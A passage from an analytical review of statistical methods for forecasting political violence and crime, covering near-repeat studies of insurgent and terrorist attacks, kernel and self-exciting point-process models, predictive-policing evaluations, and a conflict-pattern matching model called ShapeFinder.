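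In *The Battle for Baghdad*, Braithwaite and Johnson (2014) tried to separate the effect of recent bombs from that of the places themselves. They divided Baghdad into 3,456 one-kilometre squares and used data on 666 explosions from the first 26 weeks of 2005. In an average week, at most one square in 135 had a bomb.

A bomb in the same square the week before multiplied the odds of another by 2.4. For a square with average risk, that would raise the chance from about 0.7% to 1.8%. By the paper's formula, a bomb in one of the eight adjoining squares raised the odds by nearly 40%. Bombs farther away had no clear effect. A major road had a larger effect than a recent bomb, multiplying the odds by 7.1.

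Braithwaite and Johnson conclude that lasting features such as roads and population matter most. A model with only those features fitted the data better than one with only recent bombs. A model with both, plus military operations, fitted better still, and the improvement seems larger than the marginal one they describe. Its score on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra variables and is lower for better models, was 196 points lower. Statisticians usually treat a difference of ten as large. Data on recent bombs therefore probably add useful information to a map of dangerous roads, although unmeasured features may explain part of the bombs' apparent effect.

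The warning period may also depend on the weapon. In *Spatio-Temporal Modelling of Insurgency in Iraq*, Johnson and Braithwaite (2009) analysed six months of data and found that roadside bombs and other attacks in Iraq both clustered, but in different patterns.

### Al-Qaeda, ISIS and local insurgents

*Local alliances and rivalries shape near-repeat terror activity* (Chuang, Ben-Asher and D'Orsogna, 2019) covers attacks from February 2014, when al-Qaeda disowned ISIS, to the end of 2017. The data include about 11,200 attacks by the two organisations, as well as attacks by local insurgents.

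They used a formula instead of reshuffling dates. Even if attacks are spread evenly over time, short gaps are more common than long ones: a week contains six pairs of days that are one day apart, but only one pair that is six days apart. In a window of w days, the expected share of pairs that are t days apart is

P(t) = 2(w − t) / (w(w − 1))

Chuang and colleagues used windows of 44 weeks and looked at pairs of attacks by the same organisation less than 20 kilometres apart. Gaps of up to 4 weeks between al-Qaeda attacks and up to 10 weeks between ISIS attacks were more common than the formula predicts. For pairs more than 100 kilometres apart, the gaps matched the formula.

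The distant pairs are an important check because the formula assumes a steady rate of attacks. If ISIS had been more active everywhere in some months than in others, distant pairs would also have had too many short gaps. A temporary local offensive could still explain the result, as in Iraq.

Smaller organisations that competed with larger ones had longer periods of raised risk. The longest was 14 weeks, for ISIS in Yemen, which had about 300 fighters. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small groups must attack often to stay visible. Another possibility is that a small group is active for only part of a 44-week window. If all its attacks fall within three months, the gaps between them will be short whether or not one attack leads to the next.

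In the same study, local insurgents tended to attack soon after a nearby attack by a major rival, al-Qaeda or ISIS, while those organisations responded more slowly to insurgent attacks. When two groups were allies or shared an ideology, an attack by one tended to precede more attacks by the other. The next attack after a clash may therefore come from the other side. A search for repeat attacks by a single group would miss it.

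### Bursts by ETA, the FMLN and the Taliban

Some researchers look for longer runs of attacks instead of pairs. They define a burst as two or more attacks, each close to the next in place and time, with no other attacks close to the series. *An investigation into microcycles of violence by the Taliban* (Rieber-Mohn and Tripathi, 2019) summarises earlier results for ETA, the Basque separatist group in Spain, and the FMLN, a left-wing guerrilla movement in El Salvador. When "close" meant within 5 miles (8 kilometres) and 14 days, 52% of ETA's attacks and 67% of the FMLN's belonged to bursts. Using the same limits, Rieber-Mohn and Tripathi found that nearly 40% of 305 Taliban attacks in 2016 belonged to bursts.

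Such shares do not show that one attack leads to another. If a group planned in advance to bomb the same city every Monday, all its attacks would form one long burst.

The earlier data also placed every attack at the centre of its town, so two bombs at opposite ends of Madrid counted as zero miles apart. Rieber-Mohn and Tripathi avoided this by using only attacks that clearly qualified as terrorism and had exact coordinates and dates, which reduced their data from 1,061 attacks to 305. This filtering prevents false bursts but can break up real ones, since any of the discarded attacks might have belonged to one.

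Non-fatal attacks were more likely than fatal ones to occur in bursts. The researchers had expected the opposite, but the result agrees with the research on ETA and the FMLN. For these groups, a run of attacks in one area is a better sign of further attacks than of further deaths. This is a problem for a model that forecasts deaths from nearby incidents.

### Why the estimates differ so much

| Study | Data | What counted as a repeat | Result |
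|---|---|---|---|
| Townsley and colleagues | 916 bombs in Iraq over 12 weeks | Any other bomb, except at the same spot or on the same day | Highest risk within 1 km and 2 days |
| Chuang and colleagues | About 11,200 al-Qaeda and ISIS attacks over nearly 4 years | Another attack by the same organisation within 20 km, on a different day | Raised risk for 4 to 10 weeks |
| Rieber-Mohn and Tripathi | 305 Taliban attacks in one year | Another Taliban attack within 5 miles and 14 days | Nearly 40% of attacks in bursts |

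Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up their tests. They chose the limits of 20 kilometres and 5 miles, and did not observe the effect stopping at those distances. Chuang and colleagues grouped the gaps into fortnights, so they could not have detected an effect lasting two days. Townsley and colleagues had only 12 weeks of data, so they had little chance of detecting one lasting ten weeks.

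Imprecise locations also limit what studies can find. The Global Terrorism Database had exact coordinates for only 432 of the 1,061 Taliban attacks in 2016. Chuang and colleagues used the same database, so much of their data probably could not have shown an effect confined to 1 kilometre.

Some of the difference is probably real. Iraq had more than ten roadside bombs a day in early 2004, about twice the rate of ISIS's later attacks worldwide, so the next one nearby would come sooner. How a group is organised also matters, because a cell with one store of explosives may stay within a few streets, while a group that controls whole towns can plan attacks across a province over several months.

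The definition of a repeat could matter most in the United States, where most attackers belong to no formal organisation. Chuang and colleagues counted only repeats by the same organisation, so they had to discard the 46% of entries with no known attacker. *Near-repeat terrorism* (2024) describes software for finding repeat attacks by whichever terrorist organisation the user chooses, but an American police analyst would often have no organisation to choose.

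### Repeated clashes in American cities

American attacks formed one of the 12 geographic groups in Chuang and colleagues' data, but were too few to test. *Spatial and temporal analysis of political violence in the United States* shows that violent incidents are not scattered randomly, but not whether they repeat nearby. Pakalapati and Davis measured the distance from each of 600 locations to its nearest neighbour and compared the results with those for 600 random points. The distances varied about twice as much as for the random points. But the test used no dates, and a random point was as likely to land in a square mile of Nevada desert as in one of Manhattan. The same test would probably give a similar result for anything concentrated where people live, such as petrol stations.

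The paper's list of places with the most incidents is also misleading. A point in New York's Central Park comes first, with 87 incidents, and Pakalapati and Davis ask why so many happened at "this precise location". All of Manhattan had 88, so the point is almost certainly the one ACLED uses to mark incidents across the borough. One of the incidents they describe happened at a community centre in Greenwich Village, more than 5 kilometres away. An analyst who searched these data for repeats at the same spot would wrongly count many incidents that happened in different places.

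Portland is the clearest American example of repeated political violence. Multnomah County had 23 incidents in July 2020 and 33 in August, a third of its total for the whole period, and averaged about two a month the rest of the time. Street clashes, like insurgent attacks, can repeat because most participants go home unhurt and can return the next night, they know the area, and each side can respond to the other. But the protests over George Floyd's killing and the presence of federal officers were also temporary causes of violence, so the cluster does not prove that one night's clash led to the next.

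Clashes in Portland repeated far more often than deaths did. On 29 August 2020, after a convoy of Trump supporters had driven through the city, an antifascist activist shot and killed Aaron Danielson, a supporter of the right-wing group Patriot Prayer. Nearly all of the city's dozens of recent incidents had been non-fatal, so a nearest-neighbour vote with up-to-date records would almost certainly have forecast no deaths.

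Killings can also occur close together in time and place during a police operation. Renee Good and Alex Pretti were killed in Minneapolis 17 days and less than two miles apart. The first killing brought more protesters into contact with officers, which may have raised the risk of another. But a large deployment of officers to one city could explain both deaths even if the first did not lead to the second.

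### Assassinations and lone attacks

A lone attacker may choose a target because it is close to home. More than half of recent terrorism incidents were within 30 miles of the perpetrator's home city, according to START's *U.S. perpetrators tend to attack close to home*. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, cites other research in which most terrorists did not live near the places they attacked. Even if START's figure is right, it does little to help police choose where to patrol, because a circle with a 30-mile radius covers about 2,800 square miles and police can draw it only if they already know who the attacker is.

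Three fatal attacks in 2025 had very different histories nearby:

- **Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, 14 June.** A gunman killed the state legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at home. About 90 minutes earlier he had shot and wounded a state senator and his wife in a nearby suburb. Officers who had heard about the first shooting went to check on Hortman's house and found the gunman there. This was a near repeat, but the officers chose the house because of who lived in it.
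- **Orem, Utah, 10 September.** A sniper killed Charlie Kirk at a university event. On 14 June, at a protest against President Trump in Salt Lake City, a volunteer had fired at a man with a rifle and killed a bystander. That was about 55 kilometres away and 88 days earlier, a space-time distance of about 143 in kilometres. With up-to-date records, it might well have been Orem's nearest neighbour and produced a correct warning at k = 1. The warning would have been right by coincidence, since an accidental killing by a volunteer is no sign of a planned assassination.
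- **Dallas, Texas, 24 September.** A gunman on a roof fired at an immigration office and killed two detainees. On 4 July an attacker had shot and wounded a police officer outside an immigration detention centre about 55 kilometres away. In August, officers had arrested a man at the Dallas office who claimed to have a bomb. The July shooting resembles the near misses in the London knife research, because it involved a similar target and weapon. In the nearest-neighbour model it would count as a vote for "no deaths", and ACLED would leave out the bomb threat.

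These three cases illustrate the idea but don't test it, and they are well known because they were unusual. A proper test would start with every violent incident, including those that were not followed by a death, and count how often a fatal attack occurred within a set distance and time. It would then compare that count with the number expected by chance.

### National triggers and local violence

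An event in one city can lead to violence across the country. May and June 2020 stand out in the paper's monthly count of violent demonstrations, after George Floyd's killing on 25 May. Pakalapati and Davis doubt that violence in Portland and Los Angeles is independent, because national news and social media influence both. If they are right, the 1,300-kilometre distance between the cities is a poor measure of how strongly events in one affect the other.

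Pakalapati and Davis propose a "field of upsetness" to explain such links. They suppose that many people in a region become angry or insecure over a long period, partly because of messages they send each other, until a trigger turns some of them to violence. The field affects people differently depending on how susceptible they are, and it need not pass from one violent person to the next. Pakalapati and Davis say the field is as real in social life as an electromagnetic field is in physics.

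The comparison with an electromagnetic field is hard to accept, because physicists can measure such a field without waiting for the effect they want to explain. Pakalapati and Davis infer their field mainly from social conditions and news reports in places that already had a lot of violence. A better test would measure public anger in many counties in advance, then check whether the angriest counties had the most violence after a national trigger. Without such a measure, researchers can't use the idea to forecast outbreaks, only to explain any that have already happened.

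Pakalapati and Davis end with a question they cannot answer, which is why violence is so unevenly spread geographically when phones and social media have made distance matter so little for communication.

Population partly explains why some counties have more incidents than others, although the researchers see no clear connection between the two. They ranked counties by incidents per resident, which puts tiny counties with a single incident near the top. The six counties with the most incidents all include large cities or parts of them. But population cannot explain the count in Multnomah County, which includes Portland. The county had 167 of the roughly 1,800 incidents in the data, and would have had about four if they had been spread in proportion to population.

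Another likely reason is that violence needs a place, a target and people willing to travel there, even when a message can reach everyone. Online messages can concentrate violence by naming the place. After three girls were killed in Southport, England, in July 2024, riots spread to more than 20 other places. An analyst told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that calls to demonstrate at a local mosque were circulating in private groups within two hours of a vigil for the victims. National anger is probably more likely to lead to repeated clashes in cities with established protest groups, active opponents and an obvious target such as a courthouse.

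During a national wave, last week's riot in another state may be a better guide than last year's riot in the same city. This counts in favour of the nearest-neighbour model's distance formula, provided the records are up to date.

### Imitation without proximity

Imitation at a distance seems more plausible for mass shootings than for other types of attack. Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, studied whether an attacker's death or survival influences what happens to later attackers. They used the dates, but not the locations, of 200 shootings between 1966 and 2024 that each killed at least four people.

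In the fitted self-exciting model, a shooting of either type can lead to more of both types. The table shows how many more shootings each one leads to on average.

| Earlier shooting | Extra shootings in which the attacker dies at the scene | Extra shootings in which the attacker survives |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker survived | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Attacker died at the scene | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The largest effect was that attacks whose perpetrators survived made attacks whose perpetrators died more likely for about 20 days. Diouane and Silver suggest that arrests and trials keep surviving attackers in the news longer, and that imitators want the fame without facing a trial.

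The evidence that political violence repeats nearby is weak. Diouane and Silver write that they are studying the attacker's fate, not whether one shooting causes another, but their model works by adding shootings. To study fate alone, they could have kept the dates fixed and tested whether each attacker's fate depended on the previous one's. They also treat an effect as real if its estimated range excludes zero, although their model does not allow effects of zero or less. The range for the largest effect is wide, from 0.09 to 0.81.

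The estimate of 0.34 is also higher than those for the years before 2000 (0.10) and from 2000 onwards (0.25). The full model has a constant background rate, so its estimate of contagion may include long-term changes in the number of shootings. The better estimate for recent years is probably 0.25, with an effect lasting about four days. At that rate, the 36 survivors since 2000 would have led to about nine further shootings.

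Imitation can also take much longer than any of these models allow. Diouane and Silver cite research by Adam Lankford and Jason Silva on mass shooters who copied a specific earlier attacker. Nearly 80% of the copycats attacked more than a year after their role model. The average gap was about eight years, which is longer than ACLED has covered the United States.

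## Do models that weight every past event forecast better?

The nearest-neighbour model weights the k nearest incidents equally and ignores the rest. If the risk of violence jumps after an attack and then fades with time and distance, it makes more sense to use every past incident and give recent, nearby ones more weight. Models that do this have usually forecast crime and armed attacks better than the methods researchers compared them with, though some of those methods were weak. The tests measured how well the models forecast where and when incidents would happen, not whether they would be fatal.

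### Weights instead of votes

A kernel density model spreads the risk from each past event over the surrounding area and adds up the results. An event contributes most at its own location and less with distance. Many versions also reduce the contribution as the event gets older. The burglary map that Bowers, Johnson and Pease proposed in 2004 is an early example. Rosser, Davies and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Crime Mapping*, give its formula, which adds up the following for every recent crime nearby:

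(1 / weeks since the crime) × (1 / (1 + number of 50-metre squares away))

A burglary one week ago in the same square adds 1 to the square's risk score. One four weeks ago and three squares away adds 1/4 × 1/4, or about 0.06. The total scores rank squares from most to least risky, but they are not probabilities.

A nearest-neighbour vote also weights past incidents, giving a weight of 1 to each of the k nearest and 0 to the rest. Porter and Reich (2012), in *Evaluating temporally weighted kernel density methods for predicting the next event location*, tested time weights ranging from counting only the latest crime to counting all earlier crimes equally. They used 590 series of crimes in and around Baltimore County, Maryland, each linked to one offender. Accuracy varied greatly with the type of crime but fairly little with the choice of weights.

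A setting called the bandwidth controls how far, or for how long, an event's influence extends. The map marks only the places where crimes have already happened if the bandwidth is too small, and blurs dangerous and safe streets together if it is too large. Rosser and colleagues chose their distance and time bandwidths by checking which pair best predicted 60 days of later burglaries in a large British city. For a map of grid squares, the best pair was 610 metres and 55 days.

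Those figures suggest that one day matters about as much as 11 metres. The comparison is rough, because the burglary formula reduces risk differently over time and over distance. In the nearest-neighbour model's formula, by contrast, a day counts as much as 1,000 metres if distance is measured in kilometres. The right rate between time and distance could be very different for political violence than for burglary, but a researcher could find it in the same way.

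### Adding a background rate

A self-exciting model adds a background rate to the contributions of past events. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks nearby. Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, also lists infectious disease and crime among their uses. A simple version is

λ(s, t) = μ(s) + Σ A × e^(−(t − t(i))/τ) × e^(−d(i)/δ)

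where Σ means adding up the contributions of all past incidents, and

- λ(s, t) is the expected number of incidents per week at place s and time t;
- μ(s) is the background rate, the number of incidents per week to expect at s without any boost from earlier ones;
- t − t(i) is the number of weeks since past incident i, and d(i) is its distance from s;
- A is the increase in the rate immediately after an incident at the same place;
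- τ and δ set how fast the increase fades. It falls to about 37% of its full size after τ weeks, or at a distance of δ.

Suppose a city has a background rate of 0.02 incidents a week, or about one a year. Let A be 0.1 a week, τ four weeks and δ 50 km. There have been two recent incidents, one in the city itself two weeks ago and one 25 km away four weeks ago. These figures are fictional. The contributions are

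- first incident: 0.1 × e^(−2/4) × e^(0) = 0.061
- second incident: 0.1 × e^(−4/4) × e^(−25/50) = 0.022

The table shows the result of adding them to the background rate, for a later date and for a distant city with the same background rate.

| Place and date | Background | First incident | Second incident | Incidents per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city, now | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.022 | 0.103 |
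| The city, eight weeks later | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| A city 1,000 km away, now | 0.020 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.020 |

A rate of 0.103 means about a 10% chance of at least one incident in the week. The nearest-neighbour model does not estimate this probability, P(incident), so the planner has to. If 11% of incidents are fatal, the chance of a fatal incident in the city this week is about 1.1%.

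The model also gives a usable figure for the distant city, where nothing has happened recently. A kernel model without a background rate would put the risk there at almost zero, which is a serious fault in a country where most counties have no recorded incidents.

This formula's forecast also depends on the date. In the example, the weekly rate falls from 0.103 to 0.031 in eight weeks, while the nearest-neighbour model would give the same answer for both dates. With the same records, the formula always gives the later date a lower rate. An election week would therefore get a lower rate than a quiet week a month earlier, unless the modeller also let the background rate change with the calendar.

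The same weights could replace the vote on whether an incident will be fatal. Suppose only the second of the two incidents killed someone. Its weight is 0.022 out of a total of 0.083, so the weighted fatal share is 27%. Two incidents are far too few for a useful estimate, but with several hundred the method would give a probability instead of a yes or no. Exponential weights would still give the same estimate for every future date.

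### Scoring a map of burglary risk

Researchers usually score a crime map by its hit rate, the share of later crimes that fall inside the areas it flags. This is recall applied to a map. Flagging the whole city would give a hit rate of 100%, so the figure means little without the size of the flagged area. The prediction accuracy index (PAI) takes the size into account:

PAI = share of crimes captured / share of the area flagged

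A map that captures 20% of burglaries in 5% of a city has a PAI of 4. Flagging areas at random would give a PAI of about 1.

*Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), by Mohler, Short and colleagues, introduced the self-exciting model of crime by adapting the aftershock model to residential burglary in Los Angeles. According to Rosser and colleagues, the model predicted burglaries more accurately than the simplest version of the 2004 map. Some or all of that gain may have come from better settings rather than from the background rate, because Mohler and colleagues estimated their model's settings from the data, while the simplest map used fixed weights.

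Rosser and colleagues compared two kernel models whose settings they had fitted in the same way. One measured straight-line distance and flagged 150-metre squares, while the other measured distance along streets and flagged individual stretches of road. To make the comparison fair, they measured how much road lay inside the flagged squares. Over 90 days of later data, the street model captured about 20% more burglaries than the straight-line model when each covered 5% of the road network.

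The main reason is probably that burglars travel along streets and cannot walk through a railway line or a river. Between 40% and 50% of the highest-risk squares contained no part of any highest-risk street, so officers sent to them would have patrolled the wrong roads. But the gain varied from day to day. When each model covered 2% of the network, they were equally accurate on about a third of days.

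ACLED records political violence in most American cities at a single central point per city, so using street distance can't improve forecasts within those cities. It would help only in measuring how far apart two cities are.

### Simpler rules in Vienna

Police can forecast from recent burglaries without a kernel model. Glasner, Johnson and Leitner (2018), in *A comparative analysis to forecast apartment burglaries in Vienna, Austria*, tested two simple rules on 14,551 burglaries over three years. The first rule flagged a circle around every new burglary for a few days. The second flagged a circle only after a near repeat, around the later burglary of the pair, on the premise that a pair probably means a burglar is still working in the area.

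The table shows some of the results. Glasner and colleagues tried many combinations of radius and number of days.

| Rule | Radius | Days | Burglaries captured | Hectares flagged | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every burglary | 100 m | 9 | 8.4% | 340 | 10.2 |
| After every burglary | 300 m | 3 | 14.7% | 992 | 6.4 |
| After a pair only | 100 m | 1 | 0.3% | 3 | 23.4 |
| After a pair only | 300 m | 3 | 4.6% | 232 | 6.9 |
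| After a pair only | 300 m | 5 | 8.5% | 489 | 6.7 |
| After a pair only | 500 m | 3 | 14.5% | 1,021 | 5.9 |

Glasner and colleagues conclude that waiting for a pair is more efficient, because it has a higher PAI when both rules use the same radius and number of days. But it also captures far fewer burglaries at those settings, so the two forecasts are not equally useful to the police. Waiting for a pair required flagging more area to capture about the same share of burglaries: 489 hectares compared with 340 to capture about 8.5%, and 1,021 compared with 992 to capture about 14.5%.

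Its practical advantage is that it produces fewer, larger zones. To capture about 14.5% of burglaries, police would have had to cover about 13 zones instead of 35, which a force might well prefer.

The PAI can be misleading by itself. The forecasts in the third row have the highest score in the study, 23.4, but they captured only 0.3% of burglaries, or roughly 44 in three years. All the scores are also somewhat inflated because the calculation counts the whole area of Vienna, including places without apartments.

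Glasner and colleagues compared both rules with circles around randomly chosen burglaries from the three years. The rule that flagged every burglary beat this baseline when the circles were small and the forecasts short, but not when it used a radius of 500 metres or more for at least five days. The researchers did not compare the rules with a map of the city's most-burgled streets or a fitted kernel model, though police would be more likely to use either of these than random circles.

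### The forecasting contest in Portland

In 2017 the National Institute of Justice ran a contest to forecast where people in Portland, Oregon, would call the police over the following days and months. Entrants submitted their maps before the calls came in, so they could not adjust a method until it scored well, as researchers who already have the results can. The judges used the PAI as one of their two measures, and each forecast could flag at most three-quarters of a square mile.

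Flaxman, Loeffler and colleagues were among the winners with a kernel-based method. Mohler and Porter, who also won prizes, rotated the grid of squares to find the angle that gave the highest PAI. This was a legitimate way to win, but it showed nothing new about crime. It suggests that a small difference in PAI between two methods may depend on how their authors drew the squares.

### Commercial forecasts in Plainfield

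Mohler and colleagues' burglary model became a commercial product, PredPol, whose maker later renamed itself Geolitica. The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, tested the software's forecasts and described the test in *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023). It examined 23,631 forecasts produced for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between 25 February and 18 December 2018, according to Wired's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023). Each forecast named a type of crime and a place. According to *Prediction*, The Markup's page collecting the investigation's findings, fewer than 1% of the forecasts were right, which means at most 236.

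Geolitica maintained that patrols sent to the places it flagged make crime there less likely. If so, a forecast could look wrong because a patrol had prevented the crime. The journalists therefore excluded every forecast location that an officer had visited. Plainfield was the only department that gave them patrol records for a long enough period, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The exclusion could also have lowered the success rate slightly if officers had tended to visit the riskiest places. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues tested the separate question of whether such patrols reduce crime.

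Even with a success rate below 1%, the software may still have done better than chance. In a hypothetical town divided into 700 squares with one burglary a day, a square chosen at random would be right 0.14% of the time. A model that was right 0.7% of the time would be five times as good as chance, with a PAI of 5, but would still be wrong on more than 99 days out of 100. Judging the Plainfield forecasts as a statistical model would require knowing how often random squares, or the town's usual trouble spots, would have been right.

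For an officer, though, the success rate matters more. Someone who visited a flagged square every day would wait more than three months, on average, for a visit to fall on the day of a burglary. Forecasts with a good PAI can still seem useless on patrol, and political killings are much rarer than burglaries.

### Civil war in Côte d'Ivoire

*Conflict Prediction using Kernel Density Estimation* (Tapsoba, 2022) applied a kernel model to ACLED's records of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in Côte d'Ivoire, which had two civil wars between 2002 and 2011. The model divided the country into 111 squares, each about 50 km wide, and forecast which would have violence in the next month. Tapsoba fitted the model's settings on events from 1997 to 2005 and tested the forecasts on the following years.

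The baseline was a standard regression that counts past events in rings around each square, month by month, and estimates a separate effect for each ring and month. The kernel model had an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing, and the regression had 0.69. When each method wrongly flagged a quarter of the peaceful squares, the kernel model correctly flagged about 75% of the violent ones and the regression about 60%. In a month with violence in 8 of the 111 squares, the kernel model would correctly flag about six and the regression about five, each with 26 false alarms.

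Some of this success could come from simply expecting violence to continue where it is already happening, so Tapsoba also tested forecasts for squares that had been quiet for some time.

| What the model had to forecast | Kernel model | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Any month with violence | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Violence after at least one quiet month | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Violence after at least three quiet months | 0.71 | 0.55 |
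| Violence after at least six quiet months | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The kernel model kept most of its lead, probably because fighting in neighbouring squares raised its estimates for quiet ones. This is the most encouraging result for forecasting violence in places without recent incidents, although a score of 0.66 is modest.

The regression may have been a weak baseline. Narrower rings should have given it better information, but when Tapsoba used rings of 10 km, its score fell to 0.61. A model that gets worse with more detail is usually fitting chance patterns in the past data. The kernel model avoids this problem because it reduces each square's history to one number. Ranking the squares by their number of past events would also avoid it, and would have been a simpler and perhaps stronger baseline.

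Tapsoba also let the model weight fatal events differently from non-fatal ones. In the fitted model, a fatal event added almost three times as much risk as a non-fatal one, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.821 to 0.822. Tapsoba attributes this partly to unreliable records of deaths. Knowing whether earlier incidents were fatal seems to add little to forecasts of the next incident, but the test does not show whether past deaths help to forecast future deaths.

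### When local differences look like contagion

Reinhart and Greenhouse showed with simulated crimes that unmeasured differences between places can look like contagion in a self-exciting model. The gradual fading of risk in such a model therefore does not by itself show that one attack leads to another.

Zhu, Cook and Jun (2021), in *The promise and perils of point process models of political events*, used a model that can explain clusters of attacks without assuming that one attack leads to another. It assumes that each place has a hidden level of risk, which varies smoothly across the map, and that attacks occur independently once that level is fixed. They fitted it to 714 terrorist attacks in Nigeria in 2014, of which Boko Haram carried out 436 and Fulani extremists 156. Each group's attacks were more clustered than population, altitude and distance from a major city could explain. An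 analyst using a self-exciting model might have concluded from the same clusters that attacks lead to more attacks.

The results also depended on how detailed the data were. When Zhu and colleagues replaced detailed local figures with averages for squares of about 50 km, the estimated effect of population on Boko Haram's attacks fell by about two-thirds. Population still affects the attacks, so some of its effect could be counted as contagion in a self-exciting model.

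The location data were also weak. Only about two-thirds of the attacks had an exact location, and 190 had the same coordinates as at least one other attack, often because coders had used the centre of a town or district. Attacks kilometres apart can then look like repeats at one spot, as in ACLED's American data.

Combining different attackers can hide patterns as well. Boko Haram and the Fulani extremists mostly operated in different areas, so an attack by one group indicated a lower risk of attacks by the other nearby. An analysis of all 714 attacks together did not show this. A model of American incidents that treats riots, militia violence and lone gunmen as one series could hide similar patterns.

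More detailed models reduce some of these problems. Dong and Xie (2024) studied 15,940 reports of gunshots in Atlanta in *Atlanta Gun Violence Modeling via Nonstationary Spatio-temporal Point Processes*. They let the background rate depend on local income, education and other census figures, and let the influence of a shooting spread differently in different neighbourhoods. But reports surged around major holidays, and a background rate that varies only by place cannot account for that, so holiday gunfire could be mistaken for contagion, as it was in Washington.

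Tapsoba accepts that it is unclear why attacks cluster but argues that a forecaster can ignore the cause, since a cluster is a sign of danger whatever produced it. This is a reasonable defence of forecasts for the next week or month, but it is less convincing for decisions about how to respond, because stopping one attack prevents others only if attacks lead to more attacks.

### Weekly forecasts in South Asia

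*Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (Browning, Patten and colleagues, 2024) fitted self-exciting models to ACLED's records for Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka from 2010 to 2014. It modelled six types of event, including protests and riots, separately in each country, which made 24 cases. Each district or province had its own background rate, and an event could raise the weekly rate for up to a year.

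A baseline with only the background rates did worse overall than these models, so recent events contained useful information. In several cases, however, particularly in Sri Lanka, the estimated boost from recent events was close to zero, and the background rate alone would probably have been enough.

The model's background rates differed between regions but did not change over time. A tense election season could therefore have looked like self-excitement, even if no protest or riot led to another. The weekly counts may also have hidden real self-excitement, because the model treats events in the same week as unrelated. It would miss an effect as short as the two days that Townsley and colleagues found for bombs in Iraq.

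Browning and colleagues also tested whether an event raised the risk in other districts as well as its own. They chose the version with this spillover in 10 of the 24 cases, six of them in Nepal. In two of the Nepalese cases, they chose it because the calculation for the simpler version had failed. These results are weak evidence that political violence spreads from district to district.

Browning and colleagues also compared their model with a rule of the kind aid organisations often use to judge the risk of conflict. The rule raises an alarm when the number of events is far above the average of the past 12 months. In quiet regions, it often raised an alarm over a single event. In busier regions, one extreme week could raise the rule's threshold for months and cause it to miss later surges, while the model's threshold was much steadier.

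A steady threshold is convenient for an organisation that has to justify its spending, but it is not necessarily accurate. Browning and colleagues did not test whether either method's alarms came before serious violence, so the simple average may have given equally useful warnings.

In the first three months of 2015, the actual number of events usually fell within the model's predicted range, but the model badly underestimated riots, protests and explosions in Bangladesh, where a political crisis broke out. The previous year had been quiet, so there were few recent events to raise the forecast. With weekly updates, the model could have adjusted once the crisis began, but it would still have missed the start.

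Any model that relies only on the weight of recent events is likely to give a police department little warning of the first serious clash after a calm year, and a higher forecast once the streets are already violent. To anticipate the start of a crisis, a model needs other information, such as the date of a disputed election, or a way to recognise early patterns that have led to violence elsewhere. Methods that match whole conflict histories are meant to find such patterns.

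## How well does matching past conflicts predict deaths in war?

Conflicts can also be "near" each other because they developed in the same way, however far apart they were. ShapeFinder, a model built on this idea, forecast deaths in African and Middle Eastern wars more accurately than a leading early-warning system in a test covering 2022 and 2023. But it cannot predict a war in a region that has been at peace. Very simple forecasts based on recent deaths have also proved hard to outperform.

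### Matching the course of a war

In *The Geometry of Instability*, Schincariol (2026) compares the Second Congo War, which began in 1998, with the Bosnian War. In both, deaths surged, stopped for a while and then rose much more sharply. The wars started for largely different reasons. In Congo, President Kabila turned against Rwanda and Uganda, which had helped him into power, while Bosnia had declared independence as Yugoslavia broke up. Schincariol argues that nobody could collect enough data to model such decisions directly, but that a forecaster can still recognise the surge and the pause and look up what came next in similar cases.

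Anyone who searches through enough wars will find two that look alike, so one such pair proves little. A forecaster also has to count the times when a surge and a pause in deaths were not followed by more violence. ShapeFinder includes these cases because it collects every close match in the record.

Schincariol, Hannah Frank and Thomas Chadefaux introduced the model in 2025 for whole countries. It compares monthly death tolls using dynamic time warping, a method that can stretch or compress time. Here are three fictional countries:

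| Country | Deaths in months 1 to 5 | Difference from A, month by month | Difference from A after warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10, 0, 0, 50 | – | – |
| B | 0, 0, 10, 0, 50 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0, 50 | 10 | 10 |

Country B had the same surge, pause and escalation as A, but its surge came a month later and its pause was shorter. Compared month by month, C therefore looks closer to A than B does. Warping pairs A's first month with B's first two, and A's two quiet months with B's one, so the difference between them disappears.

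### From a country's history to a map

A national total hides where people are dying. In *The geometry of conflict*, Schincariol adapts the model to a grid of cells about 55 km wide at the equator. The deaths come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish project that records armed conflict worldwide, and the model uses only those from conflicts involving a government. It works as follows:

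1. Add up the deaths in each cell over the past 12 months. A cell with at least one death is active.
2. Join active cells into a zone if they are within two cells, or about 100 km, of each other. Discard active cells that have no such neighbour.
3. Turn each zone into a three-dimensional pattern. The axes are longitude, latitude and month, and each point holds the deaths in one cell in one month. Stretch or shrink every axis to the same length, and convert the deaths to shares of the zone's total.
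4. Search the record since 1989 for similar patterns. These may be a quarter larger or smaller in any dimension, and the model also tries each one turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, because a war that spreads north-west may resemble one that spreads north-east.
5. Take the six months that followed each match, fit them to the zone's size, and group similar outcomes together. The average of the largest group is the forecast.

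On the border between Kenya and Somalia in 2022, for example, people died month after month in one cell, while violence in surrounding cells rose and fell. The model found similar patterns in Egypt, in Algeria and around the border between Mali and Niger. It predicted eight cells with more than seven deaths for the first half of 2023, and the actual number of such cells was seven.

### The earth mover's distance

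To measure how similar two patterns are, ShapeFinder uses the earth mover's distance. Imagine the deaths in each pattern as piles of earth. The distance is the least work that would turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it has to move. A simple case with six cells in a row and no time axis shows the advantage:

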